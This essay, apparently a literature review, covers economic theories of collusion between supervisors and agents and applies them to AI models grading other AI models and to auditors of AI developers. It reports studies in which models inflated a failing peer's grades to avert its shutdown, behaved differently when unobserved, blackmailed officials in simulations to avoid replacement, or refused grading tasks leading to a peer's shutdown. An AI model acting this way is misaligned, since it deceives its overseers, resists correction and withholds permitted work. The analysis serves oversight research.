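His result assumes that the truth never becomes public, which seems too pessimistic for many kinds of supervision. A bridge that an inspector wrongly passed may collapse, and a company with false accounts may run out of money. Such events let the principal check the supervisor's report, although they can come long after the supervisor has left.

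### Colleagues as monitors

In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) start a chain of payments from one task whose answer the principal knows. Her team works on related tasks, such as connected parts of a program, and the answers to neighbouring tasks usually agree. She pays the person on the nearest task for matching her answer, the next person for matching that colleague's answer, and so on.

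Suppose work costs each person 100, neighbouring tasks have the same answer 90% of the time, and someone who guesses has an even chance of a match. Working raises the chance of a match by 40 percentage points, so a bonus of 250 for a match just covers the cost of working, and the expected payment is 225. If neighbouring answers agreed only 60% of the time, the bonus would have to be 1,000 and the expected payment would be 600. The principal therefore assigns tasks that are closer together, and closer to her own, than she would if she cared only about gaining knowledge.

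It would cost the principal less to have colleagues check each other in both directions, because the principal could use more of their information. But each person's incentive to work would depend on the others working, and under the cheapest such contract everyone might guess instead of working. In the one-way chain, the person nearest the principal has a reason to work whatever the others do, which gives the next person a reason to work too.

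Ichihashi and colleagues leave collusion out of their model and call it a natural next question. In the example, someone who sees the neighbour's answer can copy it and collect the full 250 without working, which leaves them 125 better off than if they had done the job honestly. The neighbour loses nothing by showing it. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest penalising reports that agree too closely when agents can talk but cannot pay each other.

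They regard side payments as more serious, because an agent could bribe his evaluator. Drawing on Strulovici's chain, they suggest giving people higher up incentives strong enough to outweigh the largest bribe from below. That could bring back the problem of growing rewards.

### A secret price for silence

In Laffont and Martimort's models, private information that the colluders already had undermined their deals. In *Making Corruption Harder* (2017, journal version 2018), Ortner and Chassang let the principal create private information by randomising the monitor's pay. The monitor knows what he would lose by taking a bribe, but the agent doesn't.

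In their model, as in Becker and Stigler's wage remedy, a monitor who takes a bribe risks his job. His expected loss is his wage multiplied by the chance of detection. In the simplest version, the agent offers a bribe and the monitor accepts if it exceeds this loss.

Suppose misconduct gains the agent 500 and a report costs him 1,000. If he knows the monitor's stake, he offers a bribe slightly above it and keeps the rest of the 500. The stake has to be 500 to deter him.

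Now suppose he knows only the probability *F*(*b*) that a bribe of *b* will be accepted. He ends up with 0.5 − *b* if the monitor accepts and with −0.5 if the monitor reports him. Misconduct does not pay as long as

*F*(*b*)(0.5 − *b*) − 0.5(1 − *F*(*b*)) ≤ 0

This simplifies to

*F*(*b*) ≤ 0.5/(1 − *b*)

Under the cheapest scheme, the agent breaks even on average with any bribe he offers from 0 to 0.5.

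| Bribe offered | Chance that the monitor accepts | Agent's result if the monitor accepts | Agent's result if the monitor refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The average stake is the integral of 1 − *F*(*b*) from 0 to 0.5, which is

0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 0.153

Ortner and Chassang's general formula gives the same figure. If the agent gains *g* from misconduct and loses *k* when reported, the average stake is *g* − (*k* − *g*) ln(*k*/(*k* − *g*)). The secret stake averages about 69% less than the known stake of 0.5. If the principal detects one false report in five, the average wage falls from 2.5 to about 0.77.

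Half of the monitors in this scheme have nothing at stake and would take almost any bribe. They still help deter misconduct because the agent cannot tell them from the others. If he offers a small bribe, the monitor may report him, and a bribe large enough for every monitor to accept would use up all he gains from the misconduct.

A simpler scheme gives half the monitors a stake of 0.5 and the rest nothing, for an average of 0.25. Ortner and Chassang compare it to undercover policing. In Operation Ampscam in New York, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors who heard about it had to consider that the next inspector might be a police officer.

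### When a secret wage helps the offender

The saving is so large partly because the monitors in the example differ only in pay. Real monitors also differ in conscience or fear, so the agent may already be unsure how large a bribe a monitor would accept. Ortner and Chassang find that random pay can make bribery easier in that case.

Suppose the principal can afford an average stake of 0.2 per monitor and the agent offers a bribe of 0.7. If every monitor has the same stake, the bribe exceeds it by 0.5. If half the monitors have a stake of 0.4 and the rest have none, the bribe exceeds the stake by 0.3 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. The effect of unequal stakes depends on how the monitors' reluctance to take bribes varies.

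| How much the bribe exceeds the stake | Share who accept if most monitors are very reluctant | Share who accept if most monitors are barely reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 84% |
| Average of 0.3 and 0.7 | 29% | 69% |

If most monitors are very reluctant to take bribes, random pay raises the share who accept one from 25% to 29%. Monitors with nothing at stake become much easier to bribe, and the others don't have enough extra at stake to make up for it. If most monitors are barely reluctant, random pay lowers the share from 71% to 69%. In Ortner and Chassang's model, random pay is always better than a fixed wage if the agent's best bribe under the fixed wage is no more than half of what a report would cost him.

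A principal rarely knows how reluctant her monitors are, so Ortner and Chassang propose a test that uses the monitors' reports. Comparing the total number of reports before and after a change in pay doesn't work, because more reports could mean more crime or more honest monitors.

The principal can instead compare monitors who are already on different wages. Agents cannot see the wages, so they offer every monitor the same bribe, and any difference in reporting must come from how often monitors refuse it. Suppose monitors on low, middle and high wages report 2, 3 and 8 offences per hundred inspections. If agents behaved as before, replacing some of the middle wages with equal numbers of low and high ones would raise the rate among those monitors from 3 to 5, the average of 2 and 8. The principal should therefore make a small change of this kind. If monitors on the middle wage reported 6,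 she should replace some low and high wages with middle ones.

Ortner and Chassang prove this rule in their 2017 paper but present no field data of their own. They cite a study from India in which more women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women while the crimes themselves fell. This supports their warning about report totals but does not test secret wages. The rule also works only for small policy changes, because agents adjust their bribes in response. It fails if monitors resent the lottery and become more willing to take bribes.

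### Paying for news of the bribe

A principal can also reward the supervisor for betraying a deal with the agent. In *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015), the agent knows his own productivity, but the supervisor has only an imperfect impression of it. To arrange a bribe, the two have to talk, which can reveal the agent's productivity to the supervisor.

The builder's costs are either 4,000 or 5,000, and a surveyor thinks they are probably low but isn't sure. If the builder offers him money to report high costs, the surveyor learns that they are low, since a high-cost builder would not need to pay for that report. The city promises a surveyor who reports the deal the 1,000 that the builder would have gained, plus whatever the surveyor loses by breaking his word, say 300. A low-cost builder who foresees this makes no offer, so the city never has to pay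 the 1,300.

The scheme costs nothing because the supervisor learns the secret only from the bargaining. In Tirole's model, by contrast, the supervisor already has proof of the agent's productivity, so he could claim the reward even without being offered a bribe, and the principal would have to pay it every time.

The promise also invites blackmail, because the surveyor could demand money from the builder by threatening to report a deal that never took place. Felli and Hortala-Vallve propose letting the builder report the threat, with rewards set so that he gains nothing by inventing one. They find that this prevents both collusion and blackmail at no cost to the principal. In practice, the rewards would be hard to set, and a city that got them wrong might have to judge between two people accusing each other without evidence.

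The law can also encourage colluders to betray each other. Basu proposed immunity for people who pay harassment bribes, and *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control* (2016) argues more generally for punishing one side less than the other.

Someone who reports a bribe may also face retaliation, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel studied. If the principal investigates only after a complaint, the agent knows who complained. Suppose instead she investigates after 80% of complaints and in 20% of cases without one. If the agent retaliates after every investigation and the monitor loses 1,000 each time, complaining adds 600 to the monitor's expected loss instead of 1,000. This protection requires the principal to ignore some complaints and investigate some innocent people.

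### Three secret contracts

Ortner and Chassang's scheme makes collusion cheaper to prevent, and von Negenborn and Pollrich claim to prevent it at no cost. They randomise the agent's payments as well as the supervisor's, and tell only the supervisor which contract applies. Their paper's title refers to George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers stay away because a seller's eagerness to sell suggests that the car is a "lemon".

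In their example, a company wants to open a branch at one of two sites, north or south, depending on which suits current conditions. The manager always prefers the wrong site, which is worth 10 to him. A supervisor can see which site is right.

No single known contract can keep both of them honest without giving up the right site. It would have to make their total pay at least 10 higher for reporting north than south when north is right, and at least 10 higher for reporting south than north when south is right, which is impossible.

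The company therefore picks one of three contracts at random, with equal probability. If north is right, falsely reporting south has the following effects.

| Contract | Payments for reporting north (manager, supervisor) | Payments for reporting south (manager, supervisor) | Manager's gain from the lie before any bribe | Supervisor's gain from the lie before any bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22, −11 | 22, −11 | 10 | 0 |
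| B | −22, 11 | 0, 0 | 32 | −11 |
| C | 0, 0 | −22, 11 | −12 | 11 |

The supervisor accepts a small bribe under contracts A and C. The manager gains 10 under A but loses 12 under C, so he loses on average even before paying the bribe. The supervisor accepts a bribe of more than 11 under every contract, but the lie gains the manager only 10 on average. The manager therefore offers no bribe. If both are honest, the payments to each average zero, so the company gets the right site for free.

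Von Negenborn and Pollrich say that the method also works if the supervisor dislikes risk or has limited liability. If the company cannot take money from her, it can offer incentive payments in contracts that it draws very rarely, so that the payments' average cost is close to zero. Contrary to Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, they also conclude that, with secret contracts, delegating to the supervisor is worse than contracting directly with both her and the agent, and a better-informed supervisor is always more useful.

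### Keeping the secret

These schemes require a principal who keeps her promises even when nobody can check. Once agents believe that Ortner and Chassang's scheme of secret wages is in use, she could save money by secretly paying every monitor the lowest wage. Ortner and Chassang suggest that she fix the total wage budget first, so that she gains nothing by paying everyone less.

The company in the site example has a similar temptation. Contract A costs it a net 11, while contract B earns it 11 when the report is north, so it would rather never draw A. An outsider could make the draw instead, but could then sell the result to the manager.

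Collusion also becomes easier if monitors can prove how much they have at stake. A monitor can't avoid low offers just by claiming to have a lot at stake, because a monitor with nothing at stake would say the same, but a payslip is more convincing. If monitors in the earlier example could prove their stakes, the agent could pay each one just enough. He would pay about 0.15 on average and keep 0.35 of his gain. In the site example, a supervisor who could show the manager her contract could arrange a profitable lie under A and B, two cases out of three.

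Ortner and Chassang acknowledge that their results depend on monitors not being able to disclose their incentives. They suggest varying how closely the principal checks each monitor instead of varying wages. A monitor usually can't document how closely he is being watched, and an honest one loses nothing under close scrutiny. In Gujarat, for example, the regulator could have repeated some auditors' measurements more often than others'.

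Repeated dealings may weaken the scheme most. Suppose an agent meets the same monitor twice and the monitor's secret stake stays the same. The agent first offers a bribe just above zero. Half the monitors accept and half report him, so he breaks even on average. If the monitor accepted, the agent now knows that this monitor takes tiny bribes and can gain 0.5 at the second meeting. Otherwise, the agent behaves. Over both meetings he gains 0.25 on average, so the scheme no longer deters him. The principal would have to change the stakes between meetings or send a different monitor.

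A standing agreement is harder to break. Before the supervisor learns which contract applies, she and the manager could agree always to report the wrong site. On average across the three contracts, the lie gains the manager 10 and costs the supervisor nothing, so a regular payment of 5 from him to her would leave both better off. Changing the lottery would not help, because judging it by average pay leads to the same contradiction as a single known contract.

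The supervisor would still have to keep her promise when the company drew contract B and lying cost her 11. She might do so if she expected to work with the manager for years. Long relationships also weaken Felli and Hortala-Vallve's scheme. If the surveyor would lose ten years of favours worth 600 a year by betraying a builder, the city would have to promise him another 6,000 or so, which would make a false accusation much more tempting.

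## AI systems that monitor other AI systems, 2020 to 2026

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that companies are beginning to use one AI model to manage and assess the work of another. In the terms of Tirole's model, the company is the principal, the AI that does the work is the agent, and the AI that grades it is the supervisor. Engineers call both programs "AI agents", but only the one doing the work is an agent in the economic sense. The company uses a grader because it can't check all the work itself, which also makes it hard to tell whether the grades are honest.

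### Does the theory carry over?

Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about AI from economic theory. The dispute began when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how AI systems might gradually gain influence at people's expense. Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took this as a prediction that AI agents would collect enormous rents from the people they work for. Economists have studied such rents for decades and usually find modest ones, so Hanson thought that anyone who expects AI to be radically different should have to justify it. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, answered that economists leave out some of the worst failures, such as an adviser who deposes the ruler. He added that they assume someone can enforce the contracts, which may not hold for very capable AI.

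In 2020, two researchers searched the literature, consulted several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Results also depended so heavily on the details of each model that a finding about one working relationship revealed little about another. Nearly all the models assumed that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they could not show whether an AI system would do something its designers had never thought of. The researchers concluded that existing results didn't settle the dispute, but that new models could help estimate what AI agents would gain.

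Hanson objected that the same complaint applies to any theory, since every theory rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Another critic thought the worry about enforcement was irrelevant because people would mostly delegate to AI by building its motives into it, and a system with the right motives wouldn't need a court to hold it to a contract.

A collusion-proof contract has to cover every favour the colluders could do each other. If the two models can think of favours that the company can't, a contract that looks collusion-proof may not be.

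Legal scholars have also made this comparison. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economic theory of agency to AI agents, along with the common law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others.

### Drexler's conditions

Drexler (2025) argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among untrusted AI systems that are more capable than people. He imagines several systems that propose answers to a question and others that look for faults in those answers. Whether they can collude depends on six conditions, most of which have a counterpart in the economic models.

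| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Related idea in economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Kofman and Lawarrée's second auditor |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails | Rewards for reporting a bribe |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed | Auditors with no ties to the agent |
| Communication | Free | Limited | Auditors who can't talk before they report |
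| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Tirole's short relationships |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared | Ortner and Chassang's secret pay |

Drexler adds that designers often have other reasons to choose conditions that make collusion harder. For example, critics with different training catch more mistakes, and a model that handles each problem separately gives more stable results.

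Other writers on AI risk are less confident that designers can prevent collusion. If twenty very capable systems would all do better by cooperating, they may find a way the designers didn't foresee, perhaps by predicting each other's choices without exchanging a message. Giving the systems different aims doesn't rule this out, because two parties can still both gain from a deal unless their aims are exactly opposed. Defenders of Drexler's approach reply that dismissing it requires something close to a proof, and that a system built to answer questions need not have aims of its own.

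A third view is that the approach could work for large groups of systems but probably not for two very capable ones that can interact freely. This view seems the most relevant to a company that has one model grade another, because only two systems are involved and they may well be similar.

The concern extends beyond grading. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn in *Breaking the Secret* (2026) that colluding AI systems could mislead their operators and compromise safety-critical infrastructure. Their sources include Hammond and co-authors' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

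### When the supervisor is also the principal

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that principal-agent theory from economics applies whenever AI agents have private information and goals that conflict with the principal's. Information can be private because each model reads material the others haven't seen, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal calculations, or because a model may reveal only part of the reasoning behind an answer.

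In this set-up, a supervising model divides up a task, assigns the parts to other models and combines the answers, so it is the principal as well as the supervisor. The other models can deceive it, but they can't bribe it to deceive anyone else. Collusion in Tirole's sense is possible only when the supervising model reports to a person or company above it. Better monitoring tools help a supervising model that is being deceived, but not a company whose supervising model is part of the deception.

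Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with an AI model would be, and suggest treating the model's public release as the start of the contract. They also address the objection that language models may not be rational, arguing that the assumption of rationality may suit AI agents better than people because developers train agents to optimise an objective. But training a model to score well doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the score, or any other payoff, once it is in use, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

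In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models a principal who chooses the size and rewards of an AI team, and finds that matching the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient. If the best supervisor and the best worker are copies of the same model, this conflicts with Drexler's advice to keep supervisors and workers different.

### Pay, stakes and favours between models

AI models don't earn wages, and the nearest equivalent is probably the reward signal in training, a score that developers use to make some behaviours more likely. Two researchers who reviewed the literature in 2020 suggested computing power as another equivalent, if a model could use it for its own purposes.

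Outbidding a bribe costs much less with an AI grader than with a person if the grader's reward is a training score. A high score costs the developer nothing, and a low one can be as low as the developer likes. The developer does have to spend money to find out which score the grader deserves. Suppose a model grades 10,000 programs a month, and the developer pays experts 50 per program to check 200 of them. The checks cost 10,000, and the developer can score the grader only on those 200 programs. These checks resemble the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

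The working model stands to lose from an honest bad grade because it might be retrained, replaced or deleted. People mind losing their jobs, but it isn't obvious that a model will act to avoid being replaced. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from several developers did so, in some cases by blackmailing officials.

A company could lower the stake, and in theory the reason to collude, by storing the models it retires instead of deleting them. Kahn notes that Anthropic tells its model Claude that the company will try to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it no longer offers. But Kahn also suggests that this promise might have the opposite effect if it gives Claude the idea that preventing deletion is important.

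Hidden transfers between models would probably be favours rather than payments. A company can record every message and payment, so it can monitor its models more closely than most employers can monitor their staff, but a lenient grade looks like ordinary work. Suppose two models grade each other, and a model loses 100 points for a failing grade. A grader that gives a false pass has a 5% chance of being caught and losing 200 points, so it loses 10 points on average. If both give false passes, each gains 90 points on average. The company would have to detect half of all false passes to remove that gain. It could instead stop the models from grading each other, which would at least prevent this exchange.

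Limited liability is extreme here because a model owns nothing and so can't pay a fine or an entry fee. Its owner can pay, but that affects the model's behaviour only if the owner retrains or replaces the model in response, or if the model already acts to protect the owner's money.

Repeated dealings are easier to prevent between AI models than between people. A company can start each session without any record of earlier ones, so neither model can return a favour or punish a betrayal. This has the same drawback as Tirole's short relationships, because a grader without memory can't build up knowledge of the model it grades. Many companies will want their models to have memory, and then past favours can matter again.

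### Collusion without a bribe

A supervisor that cares what happens to the agent may have reason to stay silent even without being paid. Two copies of one model could be in this position, because they would share any aims that training gave them.

Tirole's model can be extended to cover this. Suppose the supervisor treats each 1 that the agent loses as a loss of *a* to itself, where *a* is between 0 and 1. As before, *k* is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor. With a stake of *L* and a bribe of *t*, the supervisor's gain from silence is

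*kt* + *a*(*L* − *t*)

If *k* is larger than *a*, the maximum gain is *kL*, reached when the agent pays the whole stake, *L*. Otherwise, the maximum gain is *aL*, reached when the agent pays nothing. The reward for an honest report must therefore be at least the larger of *kL* and *aL*. For a stake of 1,000, the minimum rewards are as follows.

| How much the supervisor cares about the agent's loss (*a*) | Bribes keep 60% of their value | Bribes keep 20% of their value | No bribe is possible |
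|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Making bribes harder to pay cannot lower the necessary reward below *aL*. For a supervisor with a value of 0.8, even a complete ban on transfers would make no difference. The reward must also be something the supervisor values separately from the shared aim. If two copies care only about getting a certain program into use, no number of points for an honest report will outweigh that aim.

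Copies can also undermine schemes that set colluders against each other. In the example of Kofman and Lawarrée's two auditors, each did better by telling the truth whatever the other did. But two copies with the same instructions will often make the same choice, so a copy might reason that if it lies, the other probably will too. If *q* is the probability that they choose alike, then with the payoffs in that example, lying gives an average of 500*q* − 100(1 − *q*) and telling the truth gives 600(1 − *q*). By this reasoning, lying is better once *q* exceeds about 58%.

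Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. On the usual view in economics, the other auditor's choice is already fixed, so telling the truth is still better. But a company that relies on the scheme can't assume its models will follow that view, so it needs to know how they actually choose.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. A grader may pass a faulty program because it would have made the same mistake itself, which would look just like collusion to the company. Using a grader from another developer should help with shared mistakes and with aims that come from shared training, but it may do little about leniency towards other models in general.

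### Models that grade a peer

The main evidence on such leniency comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), which tested eight models from American and Chinese developers. "Peer preservation" is its term for actions by one model that protect another from shutdown. The researchers, led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, had each model act as a "critic" at a fictional company, and several of the tasks involved grading.

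- In one, the critic wrote a report on a year of financial results for another model and gave a grade from A to C. The figures showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines called for a C, which would lead to the other model's shutdown.
- In another, the critic marked 20 of the other model's answers against a benchmark. The answers were bad enough to fail, and a failing score meant that the company would retire the model. The researchers used three sets of answers, one of which covered mathematics, science and general knowledge.
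- A third task repeated the marking under two conditions. The critic learned either that the company was monitoring it and would retrain or replace it for disobedience, or that nobody was monitoring it.

The critic had no instructions to protect the other model. It learned only how the two had worked together in the past, from a company file, from both the file and the critic's instructions, or from its stored memory. This history had three versions, each summed up in a trust score out of 10.

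| History | Past dealings | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Good peer | Cooperative | 9.5 |
| Neutral peer | Mixed | 5.2 |
| Bad peer | Uncooperative | 2.1 |

Critics inflated the scores of failing peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. The models wrote their reasoning on a scratch pad that they were told nobody would monitor. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner, while Gemini 3 Pro produced elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. In some cases, critics graded accurately when they seemed to be under observation and inflated scores when they did not.

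The study's abstract gives rates of up to 99%, but that figure covers several kinds of behaviour and isn't the rate of inflated grades. The researchers measured inflation against a baseline because a model can give too high a grade by mistake. For example, if a critic passed a failing peer in 30% of runs but would have passed the same work in 10% of runs anyway, the inflation would be 20 percentage points.

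The models protected cooperative peers more strongly, but they also protected uncooperative ones. This suggests that they were generally reluctant to cause a shutdown and, separately, preferred good partners.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the peer deserved a chance to appeal. A refusal inconveniences the company but doesn't mislead anyone. The company knows it has no grade and can find another grader, whereas a false pass gives it no reason to look further.

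One objection is that the set-up was artificial. The researchers designed the scenarios so that honest grading would lead to a shutdown, and the models may have been role-playing in what looked like a story. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers had found that models in earlier experiments schemed to save themselves largely because their instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Song said her team's instructions contained no such language, but this does not rule out role-playing, which her team also lists as a possible cause.

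### The replication

Later in 2026, other researchers repeated the experiments on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history. They looked only at behaviours that had shown statistically significant effects in the original experiments. In most scenarios, the models again protected good peers more than bad ones.

The size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. These comparisons include behaviours other than grading. Chance explains part of the difference, since a rate of 50% measured in 50 runs has a margin of error of about 14 points. But the original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings. Google may have altered the model between runs, so a company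 can't rely on a published rate even for a model of the same name.

The replication also tested whether models favour other AI systems over people, which Song had told Kahn her team had not yet studied. The researchers kept the history the same but replaced the failing model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models they tested, leniency towards the human did not differ significantly from leniency towards the AI system. The critics' reports almost always described the employee as a person, so confusion about who they were grading doesn't explain the result.

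The researchers also tracked leniency in one small open model over the later stages of training. The model inflated grades more when it believed nobody was watching, and this difference grew from 0.7 to 5.0 points. The same training reduced other kinds of protection, so the total hardly changed. The pattern may not hold for larger models, but it suggests that developers who check only for the most visible behaviours could miss growing grade inflation.

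A language model extracted the grades from the transcripts in both the original study and the replication. The researchers checked 50 transcripts by hand, so a large error is unlikely, but there could still be a small bias.

### Favouritism rather than collusion

These results are better described as favouritism than as collusion. Collusion requires an agreement, and in the grading tasks the other model offered nothing, asked for nothing and took no part in the decision. The critic had no reason to expect a favour in return. Human employees received similar treatment, which makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. One explanation Song's team suggests seems to fit better, which is that training models to avoid harm has made them reluctant to harm anyone, including other models.

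Critics' stronger protection of good peers looks a little like an exchange, since they seem to be rewarding past cooperation. Tirole might have called it collusion, because he counted mutual affection among hidden transfers. An experiment could test whether it is an exchange by letting the failing model promise the critic something in return for a pass. The economic model of bribery would apply only if critics became more lenient when the promise was valuable.

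The distinction matters because many remedies for bribery, such as secret pay and rewards for reporting bribes, cannot help when nobody offers a bribe. A reward for accurate grades could still help, but it would have to outweigh the critic's own reluctance to give them.

Adding a second grader may not help much either. If two graders each pass a failing model in 30% of cases and decide independently, both will pass it in only 9%. If they are copies of each other and react to the same features of a case, both could pass it in close to 30%.

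Changing what the grader knows seems more promising. A company could remove the working model's name and history from what the grader sees. Bad peers get less protection but still get some, which suggests that this would reduce leniency without ending it. The company could also avoid telling the grader what a low score leads to, and have someone else decide on the shutdown. A grader that doesn't know about the shutdown won't try to prevent it, although it may guess that a low score leads to one.

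### Deposits and rewards for AI agents

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a scheme for groups of AI agents that control robots or vehicles. It resembles rewards for reporting collusion among people, but also deals with the fact that AI agents own nothing.

1. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins the group and gets it back when it leaves, provided it has behaved honestly.
2. An agent that takes part in a plan to collude can report the plan before the others carry it out. To do so, it has to put down a second deposit of the same size.
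3. The system's manager watches whether the accused agents do what the report predicted.
4. If they do, they lose their deposits, and the first agent to report receives the money. If they don't, the reporting agent loses its second deposit.

A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, holds the deposits and pays them out automatically. Each report carries a ring signature, which proves that a member of the group signed it without revealing which one.

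The size of the deposit comes from the most that colluders could gain. Suppose there are *M* tasks, each with a payoff of *u*, and two colluders take all of them. Each would earn *Mu*/2. The agent that reports receives the other's deposit *D*, so reporting is at least as profitable as colluding if

*D* ≥ *Mu*/2

Larger groups need smaller deposits, because each member would earn less from collusion and could collect more deposits by reporting it. With 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, the deposit would have to be 50,000 for two colluders and 5,000 for five.

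Liu and colleagues conclude that every rational agent would rather report than collude, so collusion can't last. Their proof assumes that the manager is honest and that the agents are independent of each other, respond only to payoffs, and collude or make false accusations only when they gain by it. The assumptions about the agents exclude copies of an AI system that share an aim and graders that inflate marks without being rewarded for it.

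In their simulations, language models controlled ten agents, and the researchers varied the deposit. Without a deposit, all the agents colluded. When the models' answers had no randomness, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. Both figures are far below the 50,000 in the proof, but they don't contradict it, because the proof covers the worst case, in which colluders take every task. They also mean the simulations didn't test the deposit the proof requires.

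Some of the results are hard to explain if the agents responded only to payoffs. Gemini and DeepSeek behaved differently when they faced the same payoffs. When the researchers removed the reward for reporting but kept the deposits, collusion by DeepSeek rose again at very high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000, even though a larger penalty should not make collusion more common.

In a small test with real robots, two robot arms competed to pick up blocks. Without the scheme, one arm offered to share its gains with a robot car that blocked the other arm. With the scheme, the models declared that they would not collude. This test has a similar limitation because the researchers told each arm to collect as many blocks as possible. It shows how models respond when told to pursue a payoff, but it is weaker evidence about models whose aims come from training.

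The scheme's protection against false accusations depends on the manager's accuracy. Suppose an agent falsely accuses four others, and the manager believes it with probability *p*. The agent gains four deposits if it succeeds and loses one if it fails, so the accusation is profitable on average whenever *p* is above one in five. A larger deposit doesn't change this threshold, because the reward grows in proportion to the deposit, although Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false reports unprofitable.

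Anonymity is also weakest where a company would need it to keep a grader honest. In a group of ten, a ring signature leaves an outsider with a one in ten chance of guessing who reported. But if no one else knows about an agreement between a grader and a working model, each can identify the other as the source of a report. They could then enforce the agreement by each putting up a deposit that it loses if it reports, which is the countermeasure that anonymity was supposed to defeat.

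Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may work less well with irrational agents or agents that can coordinate outside the system. The manager may be a harder problem, because someone has to judge whether the accused agents did what the report predicted. If a company gives that job to another AI model, it needs a way to check that supervisor too.

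## Outside auditors of AI companies, 2022 to 2026

Human organisations also check the companies that build AI models. Here the developer is the agent, the auditor is the supervisor, and the principal is whoever relies on the audit, such as a state government or the public. Under most arrangements that American lawmakers and companies set up in 2026, the developer can hire and pay its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

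### Auditors in other industries

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, argued that AI policy had embraced audits while ignoring what other industries had learned about them. They think an audit may be no better than one by the developer's own staff if the developer chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and no one has to act on the findings.

One comparison covered ten American schemes for third-party audits. In six, including those for company accounts, children's products and organic labels, the audited company picks and pays a private auditor. An official body must first accredit the auditor in all six, and two also require rotation. In the other four, such as nursing-home inspections, a regulator chooses and pays the auditors, who are public officials.

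The research they reviewed suggests that auditors tend to favour clients who can send them more work:

- Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested pick lenient stations, and they are less likely to return to one that failed them.
- Testing stations that have other services to sell pass more cars that break the limits.
- Financial auditors do lower-quality work for clients who seem willing to buy other services from them later. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client probably contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.
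- In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

The evidence is not all consistent. One study found that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets. Findings on compulsory rotation are also mixed, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works. Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence about the effect of who pays the auditor, but the experiment also changed how auditors were chosen and added back-checks.

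Raji and colleagues found two AI companies that had kept much of the control over their own audits. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped to frame the questions its auditors asked. Its competitor HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the results. They describe this as a loss of independence, but do not report that either auditor changed a finding in return for a favour.

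Proposed reforms would have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or have a central fund pay the auditor. They would also create an oversight board that can discipline auditors, require rotation and ban the sale of other services to audited companies. The model for this board is the one Congress created in 2002, after Enron, to oversee the auditors of public companies. One study found that auditors whom that board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies.

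### Proposals for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies similar ideas to the developers of the most advanced models. It proposes compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

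Disclosure would reveal some hidden transfers, so the principal could take them into account, but it would not reveal an unspoken understanding that a lenient auditor will get next year's contract. Standard terms are meant to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would stop a developer from choosing the auditor who accepts the narrowest scope, but the developer could still choose the one reputed to be the most lenient.

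The proposal to make audit procedures reproducible wherever feasible may matter just as much. A technician in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the results. But experts may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so a back-check would reveal little about whether the first auditor was lenient on purpose. Reproducible tests would turn part of this soft information into results that a second auditor could check.

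### Four arrangements from 2026

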